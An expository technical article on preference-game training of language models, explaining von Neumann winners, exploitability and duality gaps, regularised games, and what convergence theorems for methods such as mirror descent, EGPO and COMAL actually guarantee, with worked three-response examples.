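# Measuring how close a language model is to the von Neumann winner of a preference game

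## The preference game and the two measures of distance from its solution

Developers usually finish training a language model with comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer that wins. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to the comparisons, which gives every answer a single score, and then trains the language model to score highly. A newer family of methods does not use a score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) treats the comparisons as the payoffs of a game between two language models and aims for a model that no rival beats more than half the time.

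How close a model is to that target is a separate question from how it was trained. Game theory has two standard measures of this distance, exploitability and the duality gap. In this game, one is always twice the other, so they give the same information.

### From comparisons to a game

A policy π is a language model treated as a rule that gives each prompt x a probability distribution over responses. The preference function P(y beats y' | x) is the probability that the judge prefers response y to response y' on prompt x. The judge can be a group of people, a trained preference model, or a language model instructed to compare two responses. When the judge is a group of people, Munos and colleagues interpret P as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y. P(y beats y' | x) and P(y' beats y | x) sum to 1, so a response compared with itself gets one half.

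This comparison between responses extends to policies. The win rate P(π beats π') is the probability that a response sampled from π beats one sampled from π' for the same prompt, averaged over many samples and prompts. Every policy has a win rate of one half against an exact copy of itself.

In the preference game, two players each choose a policy. If the first chooses π and the second chooses π', the first receives P(π beats π') and the second receives P(π' beats π). These payments always sum to 1, so one player can gain only what the other loses. Swapping the players' roles doesn't change the game.

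If every response had a fixed score and the higher score always won, the game would be trivial, because a player could always give the top-scoring response. But majority preferences can form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one third of a population ranks three responses 1, 2, 3, another third ranks them 2, 3, 1, and the last third ranks them 3, 1, 2. Two thirds of the people then prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1, even though each person's ranking is consistent. No reward model can reproduce these majorities, because it would have to score 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1.

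Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that such cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, even with only three people judging. Their proof assumes that each person picks a ranking uniformly at random. This assumption is reasonable for pure taste but poor for prompts where some answers are plainly wrong, so I would not read the theorem as an estimate of how often real preferences cycle.

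Cycles do occur in practice, though, even with a single judge. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) documents them in the verdicts of one language model comparing chat models three at a time.

### Why an unbeaten policy always exists

In a cycle, every fixed response loses to some other response, but a policy that randomises can avoid losing to any of them. In Condorcet's population, one such policy gives each of the three responses with probability one third. Against response 1, it wins half the time when it draws 1, a third of the time when it draws 2, and two thirds of the time when it draws 3, which averages to one half. The same holds against responses 2 and 3.

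*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) introduced the name von Neumann winner for a randomised policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy, and showed that one exists for any preference function. The proof rests on von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Let v be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee when they must announce a policy and the second player may reply to it. According to the theorem, announcing first is no disadvantage if players may randomise, so v is also the lowest win rate to which the second player can hold the first when the second must announce. Because the game is symmetric, a second player who announces can also guarantee a win rate of v, which leaves the first player with 1 − v. So v = 1 − v, which means that v is one half and the policy that guarantees it is a von Neumann winner.

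The argument requires a finite set of responses, which a limit on length guarantees, but it doesn't require preferences to be transitive. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls the same object a Minimax Winner, and *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) notes that social choice theorists call it a maximal lottery. It is the strategy that both players use in a symmetric Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by switching.

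Randomising is natural for a language model, which already samples its responses, though it may seem unusual in a voting rule. Swamy and colleagues note that a lottery over several policies is equivalent to a single policy whose response probabilities are the weighted average of theirs. The theorem guarantees that a probability distribution over texts exists, but does not establish whether a neural network of a given size can represent it. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) observe in *COMAL* that averaging the outputs of several large models requires keeping all of them running at once.

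Dudík and colleagues give a reason to prefer the von Neumann winner to a simpler target, such as the response with the highest win rate against a random alternative. Adding identical copies of an option can change which response has the highest win rate, but it does not affect the von Neumann winner's guarantee. This matters for text because many possible answers are near-copies of one another.

### Best response, exploitability and duality gap

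Now freeze a policy π and let a competitor choose freely. A best response is a competitor that wins as often as possible against π. The exploitability of π is the best response's win rate minus one half:

exploitability(π) = max over π' of P(π' beats π) − 1/2

The duality gap compares the best win rate that anyone gets against π with the worst win rate that π gets against anyone:

gap(π) = max over π' of P(π' beats π) − min over π'' of P(π beats π'')

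The competitor who wins most against π is also the one against whom π wins least. Write M for that competitor's win rate. Then:

min over π'' of P(π beats π'') = 1 − M

gap(π) = M − (1 − M) = 2(M − 1/2) = 2 × exploitability(π)

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the same relation for a modified game that also penalizes both players for moving away from the reference policy, the model that training started from.

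Neither measure can be negative, because a copy of π wins half the time against π. Both are zero exactly when π is a von Neumann winner. At the other extreme, a policy that some competitor beats every time has an exploitability of one half and a gap of 1.

These are worst-case measures. Exploitability measures how much the best response wins, regardless of how hard that response is to find. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play. This program is as exploitable as one that always resigns, although most opponents would never find the line.

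### One response per prompt is enough

The maximum in these definitions runs over all policies, which is an unpleasant set to search. Fortunately the competitor never needs to randomise. On a given prompt, the competitor's win rate is a weighted average:

P(π' beats π | x) = sum over y of π'(y | x) × P(y beats π | x)

Here P(y beats π | x) is the win rate of the single response y against samples from π. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the competitor does at least as well by putting all its probability on the response with the highest win rate. The competitor can make that choice separately for every prompt, and therefore:

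exploitability(π) = average over prompts of [max over y of P(y beats π | x)] − 1/2

This step replaces a search over models with a search over texts, one prompt at a time. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) use it in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* to bound the duality gap of their algorithms, and Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) include it in their formula for the gap in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*.

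The competitor's choice of y can depend on the probabilities in π but not on the response sampled from π, so it must choose a single y that does well on average against the whole distribution. Choosing the best y for each sampled response and then averaging gives a number larger than the exploitability.

Since no prompt contributes a negative amount, an average exploitability of zero over prompts means that π is unbeatable on essentially every prompt. A small positive average is compatible with large losses on a few prompts. For example, a policy that plays perfectly on 95% of prompts and loses nine times out of ten to the best response on the other 5% has an exploitability of only 0.02. This all assumes a competitor who can answer each prompt independently. If the competitor has to come from a restricted class of policies, as in the setting of Dudík and colleagues, a policy may lose on some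 prompts, offset those losses on others and still count as unbeaten.

### A game with three responses

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues test training algorithms on a game small enough to solve by hand. There is one prompt with three possible responses, a, b and c. Response b beats a with probability 0.9, c beats b with probability 0.9, and a beats c with probability 0.8. The full table gives the probability that the row beats the column:

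| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

To find the von Neumann winner, let p, q and r be the probabilities with which it plays a, b and c. No response can win more than half the time against it. Its win rate against itself is one half, which is the average of the win rates of the responses it plays, so each of those responses must win exactly half the time. It must play all three, because if one were missing, the stronger of the other two would get all the probability, and the missing response beats that one.

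Subtracting one half from every entry gives the margins. Response a breaks even when −0.4q + 0.3r = 0, so r = 4q/3. Response b breaks even when 0.4p − 0.4r = 0, so p = r. The probabilities p, q and r are therefore in the ratio 4 : 3 : 4, and the winner is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Response c also breaks even, since −0.3 × 4/11 + 0.4 × 3/11 = 0. In a three-way cycle like this one, the weight on each response is proportional to the margin between the other two, so b gets the smallest weight because a's margin over c is the smallest of the three.

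We can find the exploitability of any other policy by computing three win rates and taking the largest. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues start their simulations from the policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Against this policy, response c wins 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64 of the time.

| Policy | Win rate of a | Win rate of b | Win rate of c | Exploitability | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always b | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
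| Always c | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Uniform | 0.467 | 0.50 | 0.533 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| (4/11, 3/11, 4/11) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The best response to the uniform policy wins only 53% of the time, even though each of the three responses in the mixture, played alone, loses at least 80% of the time to the right opponent. More generally, *ApproxED* (2023) proves that exploitability is convex in two-player constant-sum games, so a mixture is never more exploitable than its components are on average. The 53% figure assumes that the opponent chooses a strategy before the policy's response is sampled. An opponent who could see each sampled response before replying would win 87% of the time.

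Decoding matters for a similar reason, since the policy being measured is the network together with its sampling rule. A model that has learned the von Neumann winner's probabilities exactly has an exploitability of zero when it samples from them. If the same model always gives its most probable response, its policy becomes "always a" or "always c", with an exploitability of 0.4 or 0.3 respectively.

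Exploitability also depends on how decisive the judge is. If every margin in the game shrinks to a tenth of its size, so that b beats a with probability 0.54, for example, the winner stays at (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), but the exploitability of "always b" falls from 0.4 to 0.04, close to that of the uniform policy in the original game. Low exploitability can therefore come from a policy near the winner or from a judge who hardly distinguishes between the responses.

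### When the winner is a single response

The von Neumann winner can be a single response instead of a mixture. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, if no two responses tie exactly, this happens precisely when one response beats every other head to head. That response is then the only winner. Preferences that follow a reward model always have such a response, the one with the highest score.

The von Neumann winner can be a single response rather than a mixture even when some of the responses form a cycle. In one of the paper's examples, three responses beat each other in a cycle, but a fourth beats them with probabilities 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, so the von Neumann winner always gives the fourth.

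If no response beats all the others, the von Neumann winner must mix at least three responses. Two are not enough, because each would have to win exactly half the time against the mixture, which is possible only if they tie with each other. Under the same assumption of uniformly random rankings, Liu, Long and colleagues show that the chance of a single unbeaten response approaches zero as the number of responses grows. Requests for an opinion or a poem plausibly resemble that case more than requests for the date of an event do.

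### Differences of scale between papers

Authors use the same ideas but different units. Chen and colleagues and Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues subtract one half from every preference, so that an even contest pays zero. This leaves every gap unchanged, because the halves cancel in the subtraction. Swamy and colleagues, Dudík and colleagues and Ma and colleagues define the payoff as the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, which ranges from −1 to +1 and doubles every margin. An approximate winner with error ε, as Dudík and colleagues define it, therefore wins at least 1/2 − ε/2 of the time against any competitor.

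Papers also define "exploitability" differently. Timbers and colleagues add up what each of the two players loses to a best response and divide by the number of players, which gives 0.3 for "always c", as in the table. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) does not divide, so its exploitability for "always c" is 0.6. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "exploitability" for each player's own loss and calls the sum the duality gap.

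A figure of 0.1 is therefore ambiguous on its own. The best response wins 60% of the time if 0.1 is an exploitability as defined here, 55% if it is a duality gap computed from win rates, and 52.5% if it is a duality gap computed from payoffs on the scale from −1 to +1.

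## Deciding which game to measure

A policy's exploitability depends on the judge, the prompts, the competitors and the settings used to sample from the model, so a figure such as 0.05 means little until all of these are fixed. Most game-based training methods solve a modified game that penalises each player for moving away from the reference policy. A policy that solves this modified game exactly can still lose often in the original one.

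### Whose preferences, and on which prompts

Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three types of people. The first type always prefers response 2 to response 1, the second always prefers 1 to 3, the third always prefers 3 to 2, and each type is indifferent between the other pairs. If the types are equally common, the von Neumann winner gives each response a third of the time. If the first type shrinks to 23% of the population and the other two grow to 38% each, the winner gives responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23, and the uniform policy becomes slightly exploitable, with an exploitability of 0.025.

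Dividing the population matters more than reweighting it. If only people of the first type judge, response 2 beats the uniform policy two thirds of the time, so the policy's exploitability is 0.17. For each of the other two types, a different response beats the uniform policy equally often. A policy can therefore be unbeatable when the whole population judges, even though each person in it would prefer some other response more than half the time.

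In experiments, the judge is usually a model. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, fine-tune a two-billion-parameter language model on public preference data and treat its judgments as the ground truth. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues use one preference model for both training and testing, so the test measures the objective used in training. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but the results describe the game defined by the model's preferences rather than by people's.

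The choice of judge can change which model wins. Munos and colleagues compare a model trained by self-play (against itself) with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. The self-play model scores 0.741 under the preference model used in its training and 0.489 under PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model. The first score also includes the penalty for leaving the reference policy, so the judge is not the only difference between the two scores.

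*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) lets an adversary alter the preference function within a fixed budget, rather than committing to one judge, and trains the policy to maximise its worst-case win rate. Exploitability in this game is at least as high as under the original judge, because the adversary can leave the preferences unchanged. This accounts for uncertainty about the preferences, but someone still has to choose the budget. Whether a judge reports the intended preferences correctly is a separate problem.

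The prompts need to be chosen just as carefully, because their mix affects the average exploitability. Suppose a policy has an exploitability of 0.2 on requests for opinions and zero on everything else. Its average is 0.02 if a tenth of the prompts ask for opinions and 0.1 if half do. Munos and colleagues test on summarisation, Zhou and colleagues on a dataset of safety-related prompts, and Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues on general instructions, so even a perfect measurement in one of these settings would not apply to another. Hosseini and colleagues define the gap for one prompt at a time, so their definition does not specify how to weight the prompts in an average.

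### Which competitors to admit

Allowing more competing policies can raise the measured exploitability but never lower it. Hosseini and colleagues allow every policy. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, restrict the game to responses that the reference policy can produce. A standard language model gives every possible next token some positive probability, so under plain sampling the reference policy can produce any text and the restriction excludes nothing. If the reference policy samples only from the ten most likely tokens at each step, the restriction excludes almost all possible responses.

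Zhou and colleagues want to sample uniformly from all "meaningful" responses during training. They don't formally define that set, so they approximate it by sampling from the ten most likely tokens at each step, at a high temperature. This approximation is reasonable for training, but a maximum over a set without a clear boundary is hard to interpret.

An evaluator could admit only competitors whose coverage is below a chosen cap. Hosseini and colleagues define the coverage of a competitor π' as the average of π'(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over the competitor's own responses. A copy of the reference policy has a coverage of 1, and a competitor that always gives the response y has a coverage of 1 / π_ref(y | x). Without a cap, the relevant quantity is the highest coverage that any policy reaches, which Hosseini and colleagues call universal coverage.

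That value is enormous for text. A response lies at 200 nats if −log π_ref(y | x) = 200, using natural logarithms. A 200-token answer reaches this if the reference policy gives each token a probability of about 0.37, which is not unusual. A competitor that always gives this answer has a coverage of about 10⁸⁷.

The right class of competing policies depends on the claim. Fluent competitors are enough for a claim about rival chat models, but the von Neumann winner's guarantee covers every policy, including those that produce strange text that no developer would release.

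### Which policy is under test

Decoding settings are part of the policy. Suppose a network has learned the winner of the three-response game exactly. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable response, its exploitability is 0.4 or 0.3, depending on how the software breaks the tie between responses a and c, which are equally probable.

Temperature has a milder effect. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so values below 1 favour the likelier options. In this game, applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole responses gives (0.39, 0.22, 0.39), with an exploitability of 0.03. As the temperature approaches zero, the policy approaches an even split between a and c, and exploitability approaches 0.15. It reaches 0.3 or more only at the final step, when the policy always gives a single fixed answer.

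Real systems apply temperature to each token, which differs from applying it to the whole response. Munos and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they blend two models. Blending the next-token probabilities gives a different distribution over full texts from blending the full-text probabilities, because the rescaling at each step depends on the text so far. The effect of a decoding setting is therefore hard to calculate and has to be measured. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues generate their training responses at a temperature of 0.8, so anyone who runs the resulting model greedily is using a different policy.

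One must also choose whether to measure a single checkpoint or a mixture of checkpoints, because some convergence theorems cover only the average of all the policies visited in training. To sample from that mixture, one picks a checkpoint at random and uses it to generate the whole response. In the simulations of Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, an iterated form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, cycles between policies that each give a single response almost every time. Each of those checkpoints has an exploitability of about 0.3 or 0.4, while a policy that gives each of the three responses with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.033.

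Averaging the checkpoints' weights uses fewer resources but produces a different policy. Munos and colleagues try it and warn that the averaged network isn't guaranteed to behave like the mixture.

Some systems also select among several drafts. Best-of-Nash, an algorithm from Hosseini and colleagues, draws a set of candidate responses from the reference policy, solves the small preference game among them, and samples from the solution. The policy under test is the whole procedure, including the random draw of candidates. Mixing never raises exploitability above the average, so the procedure's gap is at most the average gap across the individual candidate sets. Hosseini and colleagues use this step in their proof.

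### The regularised game

In the regularised game each player pays a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that every game-theoretic training algorithm it discusses aims at the solution of this game and not of the original one. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π'(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π'. It is zero for a copy of the reference policy, and −log π_ref(y | x) for a policy that always gives y. With a penalty weight β, the first player's payoff is:

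V(π', π) = P(π' beats π) − β KL(π' ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The regularised gap is the duality gap with V in place of the win rate:

gap_β(π) = max over π' of V(π', π) − min over π'' of V(π, π'')

Nan and colleagues average both the win rate and the penalty over prompts, so a competitor free to choose any policy can still treat each prompt separately. The derivation below therefore drops the prompt x.

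Against a fixed π, the competitor chooses π' to maximise:

sum over y of π'(y) × [P(y beats π) − β log(π'(y) / π_ref(y))]

Define a policy π̂ that reweights the reference policy by how well each response does against π:

π̂(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y beats π) / β) / Z

Here Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives P(y beats π) = β log(π̂(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z. When we substitute this into the competitor's objective, the reference policy cancels:

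β log Z − β KL(π' ‖ π̂)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical policies, so the best response is π̂, the closed form that Zhou and colleagues use. Unlike the best response in the original game, which can be a single text, π̂ gives some probability to every text the reference policy can produce.

The same expression gives the gap. A competitor that copies π gets a payoff of exactly one half, and it falls short of the best response by β KL(π ‖ π̂). The gap is twice that shortfall:

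gap_β(π) = 2β KL(π ‖ π̂)

The regularised gap is zero exactly when π is its own best response, meaning π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y beats π) / β). Munos and colleagues prove that exactly one policy satisfies this condition. For text, the formula is hard to estimate from samples because the normalising constant Z is a sum over all possible responses.

### A zero regularised gap with a large ordinary one

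Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the factor exp(P(y beats π) / β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β). As β grows, the factor approaches 1 for every response, so the regularised solution approaches the reference policy, no matter how exploitable that policy is. If the reference policy in the three-response game is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the solution's exploitability approaches 0.14 and its ordinary gap approaches 0.28, while its regularised gap stays at zero.

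Solving the game numerically for three values of β shows how the two measures come apart:

| β | Regularised solution | Exploitability of that solution | Regularised gap of the reference policy | Regularised gap of the von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.356, 0.269, 0.375) | 0.005 | 0.256 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | (0.275, 0.280, 0.445) | 0.030 | 0.096 | 0.024 |
| 1 | (0.185, 0.471, 0.344) | 0.133 | 0.009 | 0.244 |

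At β = 1, the regularised gap ranks the policies in the wrong order for the original game. The untrained reference policy has a small gap, while the exact von Neumann winner has a large one because it has moved away from the reference policy. Readers therefore can't interpret a regularised gap without knowing β and the reference policy.

The first row may suggest that a small β makes the problem negligible. It does so here because the reference policy gives every response a probability of at least 0.2. For text, consider a competitor that always gives one response y. No competitor gets a payoff above one half against the regularised solution π_β, so:

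P(y beats π_β) − β × (−log π_ref(y)) + β KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) ≤ 1/2

The last term on the left is never negative, so we can drop it:

P(y beats π_β) − 1/2 ≤ β × (−log π_ref(y))

With β = 0.01 and a response at 200 nats, the right-hand side is 2, which rules nothing out because no response can win by more than one half. At this β the bound is informative only below 50 nats, which means short or very predictable answers. Munos and colleagues use a weight of 0.008, which raises the threshold to about 62 nats. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues run Zhang and colleagues' algorithm at two much lighter settings, which work out at about 0.003 and 0.0007. At the lighter of these, the bound for a response at 200 nats is 0.13, which rules out a win by more than that margin, provided that training reaches the solution. When the bound is vacuous, a zero regularised gap cannot show whether the policy is exploitable.

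Zhou and colleagues prove a related result for the whole gap. If the reference policy is uniform over a finite set of responses, the ordinary gap is at most the regularised gap plus 2β times the logarithm of the number of responses. For 200-token texts over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that logarithm is about 2,300, so β would have to be about 0.00002 to keep the extra term below 0.1. Responses sampled from the uniform reference policy would also be gibberish.

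### The case for regularising and the case against

Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A preference model is likely to be more accurate on responses like those it learned from, which often come from the reference policy, and a developer may want to keep the trained model close to one already known to be safe. The penalty also steers competitors toward plausible language without forbidding strange strings.

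The regularised solution keeps part of the original guarantee, too. The argument behind the bound works for any competitor π', and gives:

P(π' beats π_β) ≤ 1/2 + β × [KL(π' ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_β ‖ π_ref)]

So the solution wins at least half the time against any competitor that is at least as close to the reference policy. At β = 0.01, a competitor 10 nats further from the reference policy than the solution can win at most 60% of the time. These bounds make precise Zhang and colleagues' remark that their solution wins at least half the time if the KL terms are negligible.

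There is some evidence that the penalty helps training. With a preference model as judge, Zhang and colleagues find that it raises their model's win rate from 41.6% to 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 36.5% to 37.8% on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that compare answers with those of a fixed baseline. With a reward model as judge, the gains are 2.2 and 1.1 points. All four differences are gains, but they are close to the sampling error on benchmarks of 805 and 500 questions, and none of them measures exploitability. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues report a clearer sign of instability without the penalty. Their unpenalised method improves fastest at first, then falls behind as its answers grow rapidly longer.

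The same paper makes the main case against regularising. The game was meant to find a policy that wins at least half the time against every competitor, and the regularised solution loses this guarantee. In the three-response game, the regularised algorithm converges to a point away from the von Neumann winner. Chen and colleagues call the resulting bias in the original game's gap unavoidable.

*COMAL*, the algorithm of Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, keeps the penalty during training but removes the bias by updating the reference policy. It solves the regularised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. If this process converges, the solution equals its own reference policy, so the factor exp(P(y beats π) / β) must be the same for every response the policy gives. Each of those responses must then beat the policy exactly half the time. The proof that the process reaches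 a von Neumann winner assumes that some winner gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce, and that each regularised game is solved exactly.

The critics are right about what to measure, even if regularisation is the better way to train. The regularised gap is a good way to check whether an algorithm has solved the game it was given. Supporting the claim that no rival beats the model more than half the time requires measuring the ordinary gap against a stated class of competitors, with the decoding settings users will get.

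## What convergence theorems and simulated games show

The ordinary gap of a language model is hard to measure. Most game-based training methods come with a theorem that their policies approach either a von Neumann winner or the solution of the regularised game, but none of the theorems discussed here gives a usable bound on the gap of a trained language model. They apply to policies that store a separate, freely adjustable number for every response, and most of them assume exact win rates. Small simulated games can meet both conditions, and the gap can be calculated exactly in them.

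### How a regret bound becomes a gap bound

The oldest of these results come from the theory of online learning. In each round, a learner chooses a policy and then finds out how well every possible response would have done. In self-play, the opponent in round t is the learner's own policy π_t, so response y would have won with probability P(y beats π_t), while the learner wins exactly half the time. The regret after T rounds is the amount by which the best single response would have outscored the learner:

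regret(T) = max over y of [sum over t of P(y beats π_t)] − T/2

Now let π̄ be the average policy, an equal mixture of all T policies. The win rate of y against π̄ is the average of its win rates against the individual policies. Dividing the regret by T therefore gives:

regret(T) / T = max over y of P(y beats π̄) − 1/2 = exploitability(π̄)

The gap of the average policy is exactly twice the regret per round, so any bound on regret also bounds this gap.

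The usual learner is mirror descent, in the form also called multiplicative weights. With a step size η, it raises the probability of each response according to how well that response does against the current policy:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η P(y beats π_t)) / Z_t

Here Z_t makes the probabilities add up to 1. If mirror descent starts from the uniform policy over n responses and uses the best fixed step size, then by a textbook bound the exploitability of its average policy after T rounds is at most √(log n / (2T)), so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

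The bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of responses, so it stays moderate even for text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 1,151. The bound reaches 0.05 after about 230,000 rounds. But every round requires the exact win rate of all 10⁵⁰⁰ texts, and the result is a mixture of 230,000 policies.

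### Why the average says nothing about the last checkpoint

Developers release one checkpoint, and a small gap for the average doesn't imply a small gap for any single policy in it. Suppose training in the three-response game passes through eleven checkpoints, where four always give a, three always give b and four always give c. Their average is exactly the von Neumann winner, so the regret is zero, yet every checkpoint has an exploitability of at least 0.3.

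For mirror descent the problem is worse than a missing proof. Let π* be the winner of that game, (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). One update changes the KL divergence from π* to the current policy by:

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − η P(π* beats π_t)

Every response ties with this winner, so the last term is η/2. Z_t is the average of exp(η P(y beats π_t)) over responses drawn from π_t, and the average win rate of those responses is one half. Because the exponential is convex, log Z_t is at least η/2. The divergence therefore never shrinks, and it grows unless all three responses do equally well against π_t. From the starting policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), one step with η = 0.3 raises it slightly, from 0.1220 to 0.1225, and every later step raises it further.

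Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that when the game is regularised with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, the last checkpoint of mirror descent converges to the regularised game's solution. If the step size η is at most β/(β² + 0.5), where β is the penalty's weight, each step multiplies the divergence from that solution by at most 1 − ηβ/2. At the largest permitted step size, that factor is about 0.9999 for β = 0.01 and 0.999999 for β = 0.001. Cutting β by a factor of ten brings the solution closer to that of the original game but requires about a hundred times as many steps.

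### What each method's theorem covers

The other methods modify mirror descent. SPPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization) approximates each step by regression. ONPO, an "optimistic" version, uses the previous round to predict the opponent's next policy. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) adds a pull towards a "magnet" policy and periodically replaces the magnet with the current policy, much as COMAL updates its reference policy.

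EGPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, starts each update with a trial step. It then computes the win rates against the trial policy and uses them to take the real step from the original policy. The optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU), which Chen and colleagues analyse, saves computation by reusing the win rates from the previous trial step.

The table gives the proved rates, leaving out logarithmic factors. "Geometric" means that the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

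| Method | Policy covered | Regularised game | Steps to an ordinary gap of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent without a penalty, SPPO | Average | Not applicable | About 1/δ² |
| ONPO | Average | Not applicable | About 1/δ |
| Mirror descent with a penalty, INPO | Last | Geometric | No result |
| Nash-MD | Last | Geometric, down to a floor set by the step size | No result |
| MPO | Last | Geometric | About 1/δ² |
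| EGPO | Last | Geometric | About 1/δ |
| COMAL | Last | Geometric within each round | Converges, with no stated rate |
| OMWU | Last | Not applicable | About log(1/δ), after a burn-in period |

INPO comes from Zhang and colleagues, and Nash-MD from Munos and colleagues. The papers disagree on some entries. Zhou and colleagues credit penalised mirror descent with convergence of the average only, and INPO with a rate of 1/T, but Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that the last checkpoint converges geometrically for both. A weaker entry in such a table may only reflect a weaker proof.

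The entry for MPO also needs a qualification, because the proven convergence rate does not cover the version that trains language models. Wang and colleagues prove that the gap falls in proportion to 1/√N after N changes of the magnet. Their proof assumes a smooth measure of distance between policies and at one point sets it to the squared Euclidean distance. MPO uses the KL divergence, which is not smooth in this sense because its gradient grows without limit as a probability approaches zero.

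### A winner that must use every response

OMWU has the best rate for the original game, but Chen and colleagues assume that some von Neumann winner gives every response a positive probability. COMAL's proof assumes the same for every response the starting model can produce, and Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues call this condition mild.

The condition that a von Neumann winner gives every response positive probability is very strong for text. Any response that a winner plays must win exactly half the time against that winner. A language model can produce any string under plain sampling, so a page of random characters would have to tie with the best possible policy. A single response that loses to all the others is enough to violate the condition.

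The condition is rare in abstract games as well. Suppose each margin is drawn independently from a continuous distribution symmetric around zero. With an even number of responses, the equations that make every response tie almost never have a nonzero solution. With an odd number n, they have one solution up to scale, and every pattern of signs in it is equally likely. The solution gives valid probabilities only if all its entries share one sign, so the chance that the condition holds is 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹, or 1 in 4 for three responses and 1 in 1,024 for eleven.

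Even where the condition holds, the bound depends heavily on ε, the probability of the rarest response in the winner that OMWU approaches. The burn-in period grows with 1/ε⁶, among other factors. This greatly improves on the earlier bound by Wei and co-authors, which contains exp(4 log n / ε), where n is the number of responses. With ten responses and ε = 0.05, the old factor is 10⁸⁰ and 1/ε⁶ is 64 million. But with 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses, ε cannot exceed 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, so 1/ε⁶ is at least 10³⁰⁰⁰.

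Chen and colleagues believe their bounds are loose, so real convergence may be much faster. But some dependence on the particular game is unavoidable. They cite a 2024 result by Cai and co-authors showing that the last checkpoint of OMWU can converge arbitrarily slowly even in games with two actions.

### Putting text-sized numbers into EGPO's theorem

EGPO's main theorem doesn't require the winner to use every response, and it allows for noise, so it looks like the most promising candidate for a language model. Let n be the number of responses and π_β the regularised solution. If η is at most 1/(β + 2n + 1) and the win rates are exact, Zhou and colleagues prove that after T updates:

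gap_β(π_T) ≤ (2n²/β + 4/η) × KL(π_β ‖ π_0) × (1 − ηβ)^T

If training starts from the reference policy (π_0 = π_ref), the divergence in the bound is at most 1/(2β), which is 50 for β = 0.01. If the divergence were larger, the penalty would be so high that switching to the reference policy would improve the payoff, which is impossible at the solution.

For texts of 100 tokens, n is 10⁵⁰⁰. The step size can then be at most 5 × 10⁻⁵⁰¹. The bound starts at about 10¹⁰⁰⁴, although the regularised gap of the reference policy cannot exceed 1, and falls below 0.1 after about 5 × 10⁵⁰⁵ updates.

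These numbers come from one step of the proof, not from the game. The proof uses the largest row sum of the preference table, which can be as large as n, to bound how much a change of policy can alter the win rates. The largest single entry, which is at most 1, would be enough. With that replacement, the permitted step size becomes 1/(β + 3), the factor 2n² becomes 2, and the bound at β = 0.01 falls below 0.1 after about 3,500 updates.

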